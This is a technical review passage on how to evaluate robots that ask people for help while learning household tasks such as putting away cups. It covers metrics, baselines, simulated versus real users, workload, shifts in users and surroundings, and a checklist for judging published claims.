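| Measure | What to record | How a poor robot could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of cups that end up where the owner wanted them | It asks about every cup |
| Coverage | Share of cases in which the robot's set of answers contains the right one | It includes every possible answer |
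| Help rate | Share of cups it asks about | It never asks |
| Human effort | Seconds spent answering, steering, watching and waiting | It fails so early that there is little left to do |
| Unnecessary requests | Requests about cups it would have handled correctly alone | It asks only when it has already failed |
| Missed requests | Failures it did not ask about in time | It asks about every cup |
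| Performance after retraining | Success on new cups without help | It used far more of her time to learn |
| Workload | Her answers to a questionnaire | It makes mistakes that she does not notice |
| Trust | Her answers, and how often she checks its work | It sounds sure of itself |

A robot that always asks for help makes no mistakes if the answers are right, but it saves its owner little work, so success rate and help rate should be reported together. Norton and colleagues list a suitable tool, the accuracy-rejection curve. Engineers rank the cups by the robot's uncertainty, hand the most uncertain ones to the person, and plot the robot's accuracy on the rest. Suppose a robot gets 80 of 100 cups right. If the 20 most uncertain cups include 15 of its 20 mistakes, its accuracy on the other 80 is 75/80, or 94%. If its uncertainty is no better than chance, those 20 cups include only four mistakes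 on average, and its accuracy stays at 80%.

Coverage needs a breakdown by type of case. Suppose that half the instructions are ambiguous, and that the robot's sets contain the right answer for 100% of the clear instructions and 70% of the ambiguous ones. Overall coverage is then

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%

The robot meets an 85% target even though its sets leave out the right answer for three in ten ambiguous instructions. If only one instruction in five were ambiguous, coverage on those could be as low as 25% and overall coverage could still be 85%. Each group also needs enough cases to estimate its coverage precisely. With 40 ambiguous instructions, measured coverage of 70% is compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 84%. With 160, the range is about 63% to 77%.

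Averages over time can mislead in the same way. In tests of software agents, Lin and colleagues found that the agents were overconfident late in a task, but pooling early and late steps hid this.

To count unnecessary and missed requests, engineers have to know what would have happened without help. Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, arranged this by causing the failure themselves. Their two-armed robot compares each movement it is about to make with movements from successful runs, and hands control to an operator when the match is poor. While the robot was opening a box, they shifted the box by 5 cm in ten runs and left it alone in ten others. A request counted as valid if it came no later than three seconds after the failed grasp. They then calculated

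recall = valid requests / (valid requests + missed requests)
precision = valid requests / (valid requests + extra requests)

| Method | Recall, box shifted | Precision, box shifted | Ordinary runs with a needless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| RND-DAgger (asks when a situation looks new) | 80% | 16% | 90% |

LazyDAgger made needless requests in eight of ten ordinary runs but no extra requests when the box had moved, so a test with only shifted boxes would have missed the problem. AutoIntervene's perfect scores are uncertain because, even with no false alarms in ten runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 26%.

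A success rate also doesn't measure how many needless movements a robot makes while completing a task. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) counted needless recovery movements in 120 successful runs per method. Policies trained on corrections that came after a mistake made 214 such movements, and policies trained on earlier, preventive corrections made 21.

Counting only the time people spend correcting a robot can understate their effort. In *Robots that Collaborate* (2026), people actively corrected the robot for an average of 14.2 seconds per run on a task with a bed, or 12.5% of the run. Someone who also had to watch the rest would have spent nearly two minutes in total. Low times can also mislead because a short trial may have failed early, as *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) points out.

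*Reward-DAgger* (2026) combines success and effort into one score, which is high when the person and robot together succeed often and few attempts need an expert. On a stacking task, Diff-DAgger finished with a better score than Reward-DAgger (0.783 against 0.731), but its robot succeeded alone in 70% of trials, compared with 80% for Reward-DAgger's. The combined score measures how the person and robot perform together during training, so it cannot replace a test of the robot after retraining.

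### Four comparisons

| Comparison | What to keep equal | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never asks | The starting policy | Whether help is useful at all |
| The robot asks at random times | The number of labels | Whether it chooses good moments |
| The person decides when to step in | The person and the training method | Whether the robot's timing is better than hers |
| The person gives extra demonstrations in advance | Her total time | Whether taking part is better than passive learning |

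A comparison with asking for help at random is easy to run and can change the conclusion. In the CoinRun study by Trinh and colleagues, the rules based on confidence looked useful until the researchers also tried asking at random.

The last comparison is the direct test against passive learning, and it depends on how engineers count the owner's time. Suppose the robot asks 12 questions that take 20 seconds each to answer, and the owner watches it for another six minutes. She has spent ten minutes, so if a demonstration takes 40 seconds, the passive robot should get 15 extra demonstrations. It would get only six if engineers counted just the time she spent answering. The total should also include time spent on attempts that produced no usable example, as it does in *SteerUMI* (2026).

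Few studies make this comparison, and none of the three below kept total human time equal.

| Study | Success after more demonstrations | Success after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016): 60 runs of each kind | 60% | 40% |
| He and colleagues, lifting unfamiliar objects: 132 steps of demonstration, 80 of correction | 31% | 63% |
| Tang and Zhi, seven tasks: about 465 seconds of demonstration, 123 of correction | 56% | 80% |

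In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, ten people taught a robot to separate one object from a cluster. To correct it, they watched what it had done and then labelled each situation with the movement they suggested, as in DAgger. They could not see what those movements would have led to, and their labels were often inconsistent. In simulations with a perfect teacher, a simple linear policy learned better from situations the robot had reached itself than from the teacher's demonstrations, but the choice made no difference for a more flexible policy.

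Tang and Zhi had an operator take over the arms and see the effect of each correction. Their policies started from 30 demonstrations per task and succeeded in 30.9% of trials. Ten more demonstrations raised this to 56.0%. Two rounds of corrections raised it to 68.6% with the operator choosing when to take over, and to 80.0% with the robot choosing. The robot's timing was better on five of the seven tasks, and the operator's was better on the other two by one trial out of 25.

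This is the best evidence so far that a robot can learn more by asking than from extra demonstrations, but it is less certain that asking saves time. The 123 seconds count only the time the operator was in control. The corrections came from ten successful runs per task, and a demonstration took roughly 30 to 50 seconds, so an operator who watched all ten runs would have spent about 300 to 500 seconds. That is close to the 465 seconds for the extra demonstrations. The study also didn't include a robot that asked at random for comparison.

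*Robots that Collaborate* gave every method 80 recordings per robot and replaced 24 of one robot's ordinary recordings with corrections. This controls for the amount of data but not for the person's time. *I3L* (2026) compared collecting 100 runs on an unchanged policy with collecting them in four rounds of 25 and retraining the policy between rounds. Retraining between rounds raised the success rate by 3.6 percentage points on one task and 10 points on two others.

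The main tests of ConformalDAgger and UPS compared them with other methods that learn from interventions, and COIL's compared it with other planners. These tests do not show whether the robots would have done better if people had used the same time to give demonstrations. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) left passive methods out of its study with 26 people because, in those methods, the teaching ends before the robot starts to learn. The robot therefore cannot guide the teaching, but researchers could still compare the workload and results of passive and active methods.

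### People who do not behave like programs

Many experiments use a simulated person who always answers, is always right, never changes her mind and finds every question equally easy. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) examined the assumption that every question is equally easy. A robot that always asks about whatever it is least sure of may jump from mugs to laundry to glasses. They argue that such questions reduce the data the robot needs but can slow the teacher down or cause more errors. In a study with 26 people and a small humanoid robot, they compared this strategy with one in which each question followed naturally from the last, and with a mixture of the two. The mixture gave a good compromise between the robot's learning and the teacher's workload.

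A robot can learn more from a clear question than from a confusing one that is more informative in theory. Suppose a yes-or-no question splits the possibilities evenly but is unrelated to the previous question, so the owner answers wrongly 15% of the time. Her answer provides 0.39 bits of information. A question that follows from the previous one might split the possibilities 30 to 70, which is less informative in theory, but if she answers it wrongly only 5% of the time, it provides 0.62 bits. Racca (2020), in *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning*, concludes that efficient questions may not be the best ones when teachers can be absent or mistaken.

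Simulated people also step in at the wrong moments. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robots in 24 training runs. People usually intervened after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. Many simulations instead assume that a person intervenes when the robot's current action is bad, but the robot's actions were about equally good whether or not people intervened. The corrections were also worse than full demonstrations by the same kind of people, and sometimes followed a different strategy from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side.

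They therefore built a simulated person who usually steps in when

V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ

where V estimates how well the task is going and δ is the least progress she will accept. If V rose only from 0.50 to 0.51 and δ is 0.05, she will probably intervene. With this model, six learning methods came out in exactly the same order as with real people, and two other models of intervention agreed less well. The real ranking came from only four people and two tasks, so this is a promising start and not a replacement for user studies. It also suggests that simulations exaggerate how much a watching person catches, since an owner who waits for progress to stall won't interrupt a robot that is smoothly stacking her porcelain cup.

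A model that predicts when people will intervene must also beat a trivial guess. In *MILE* (2025), people intervened about 30–40% of the time, so always predicting "no intervention" would have been right 60–70% of the time.

Before recruiting anyone, engineers can make their simulated owner less cooperative, for example by having her ignore 30% of requests, answer 10% wrongly and change one preference halfway through. If a method's advantage disappears, it depended on an unusually cooperative owner. With a real owner, engineers should ask some questions twice, a week apart. If she changes her answer for ten of 100 cups, they shouldn't expect the robot to match her first list completely.

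### Workload, interruption and over-reliance

In Hu, Zuo and colleagues' *EgoAsk* (2026), 18 people wearing smart glasses tidied household objects while teaching a robot where the objects belonged, how people used them and who owned them. Each person tried three setups, with the order balanced across participants. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, where higher is worse.

| | Person decides what to teach | Robot asks after the task | Robot asks during the task |
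|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Keeping track of what the robot lacks | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall what she was doing | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| People who liked it best | 2 | 5 | 11 |

The robot's questions clearly relieved people of working out what it needed to know, but overall workload did not change, so a single workload score would have missed the main benefit. The evidence on interruption is weak because the test across all three arrangements was not significant. In interviews, some people wanted to finish tidying first and one asked for a way to pause the questions, so the most popular arrangement would not suit everyone.

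Most participants were undergraduates, the objects were not their own, and each session lasted about an hour. The study could not measure over-reliance because participants never saw the robot use what they had taught it. Engineers could measure it by programming two robots, one that asks questions and one that stays silent, to misplace the same ten cups, then counting how many the owner finds. If she finds eight of the silent robot's mistakes and four of the asking robot's, the questions have made her less watchful.

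Two other recent studies are limited by their design. *BlenDAgger* (2026) recruited 15 people to compare blended control with ordinary takeovers and analysed data from 14, nearly all of whom had little experience with robot arms. The study balanced the order in which people tried the two methods, but the retrained robot had learned from an expert's data instead of theirs, so the study could measure how novices felt about correcting a robot but not how well it learned from them. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), everyone used teleoperation first, then help on request, then full autonomy, so practice and tiredness could explain part of any difference in workload.

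There is little evidence about long-term use. *From Canada to Japan* (2025) found that mental demand was about 15% higher in a second session of teleoperation, although no other part of the workload questionnaire changed significantly. Two sessions cannot show whether an owner will still answer questions after three months. A home trial should record how many requests the owner ignores each week, because the robot may seem less demanding only because the owner has stopped responding.

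### Changing the owner, the kitchen and the task

To test how the robot handles a change of user, engineers can find two people who want the shelves arranged in opposite ways. The robot works for one, then for the other, then for the first again. The engineers count the cups it misplaces before it asks for help and the questions it asks before it serves the second person as well as it served the first. They also check whether it has to relearn the first person's wishes when she returns. In a control run, the same person comes back after an equal break, because the help rate might rise for a reason other than the change of user.

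A test of how a robot handles new surroundings should include harmless changes as well as harmful ones. The robot should not ask more questions because the wall has been repainted, but it may need to if the shelf has moved by 5 cm. The hardest case is a change that barely shows in the camera images. Tang and Zhi lowered an object so that it looked much the same but the usual grasp failed. Their robot asked for help in all ten runs. A version that did not keep track of its place in the task asked in only three, because it could repeat the failed grasp without asking.

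The test can use a mug too wide for the robot's gripper as a task the robot cannot learn. The robot should stop asking for lessons and leave the mug to the owner, as COIL did. The test also needs an object that is difficult but learnable, because otherwise a robot that gives up immediately would do well. If each lesson on that object works half the time, a robot that gives up after one failure abandons the skill in half of all cases. A robot that gives up after three failures abandons it in only one case in eight, but it wastes three lessons on the wide mug.

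### A checklist for a published claim

Suppose a company announces that asking for help raised its robot's success rate from 70% to 92%, with only five minutes of human effort. The robot put away 200 cups, asked about 20 of them and needed 15 seconds of help each time. This example is invented, including the details below.

| Question to ask | Answer in the details | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| How does the same robot do with its requests switched off? | 176 of 200 cups right, or 88% | Help during the test added 4 points, not 22 |
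| Did the comparison robot have equal training? | No, the asking robot had also learned from 60 earlier corrections | The other 18 points may come from extra data |
| Was there a passive robot with the same human time? | No | Demonstrations might have worked as well |
| Is it better than asking at random? | It corrected 8 failures; 20 random requests would correct 2.4 on average | Its timing is better than chance |
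| How many requests were unnecessary? | 12 of 20 | Most interruptions achieved nothing |
| How many failures did it not ask about? | 16 of 24 | The owner still has to check the cupboard |
| Are the results similar for every kind of case? | 158 of 160 mugs right, 26 of 40 porcelain cups | The average mostly reflects the mugs |
| Does the effort include watching? | No, an engineer watched for 100 minutes | The five minutes cover only the answers |
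| Who helped, and how did they find it? | One of the robot's designers; no questionnaire | Nothing is known about ordinary owners |
| Did anything change after training? | No | The robot may not notice a new user or shelf |

The company could fairly claim that the robot asked for help in time to prevent eight of 24 failures while one of its designers was watching. To claim that asking was a better way to learn than demonstrations, it would need to have the designer give a second robot demonstrations for the same amount of time, then test both robots on the same cups.
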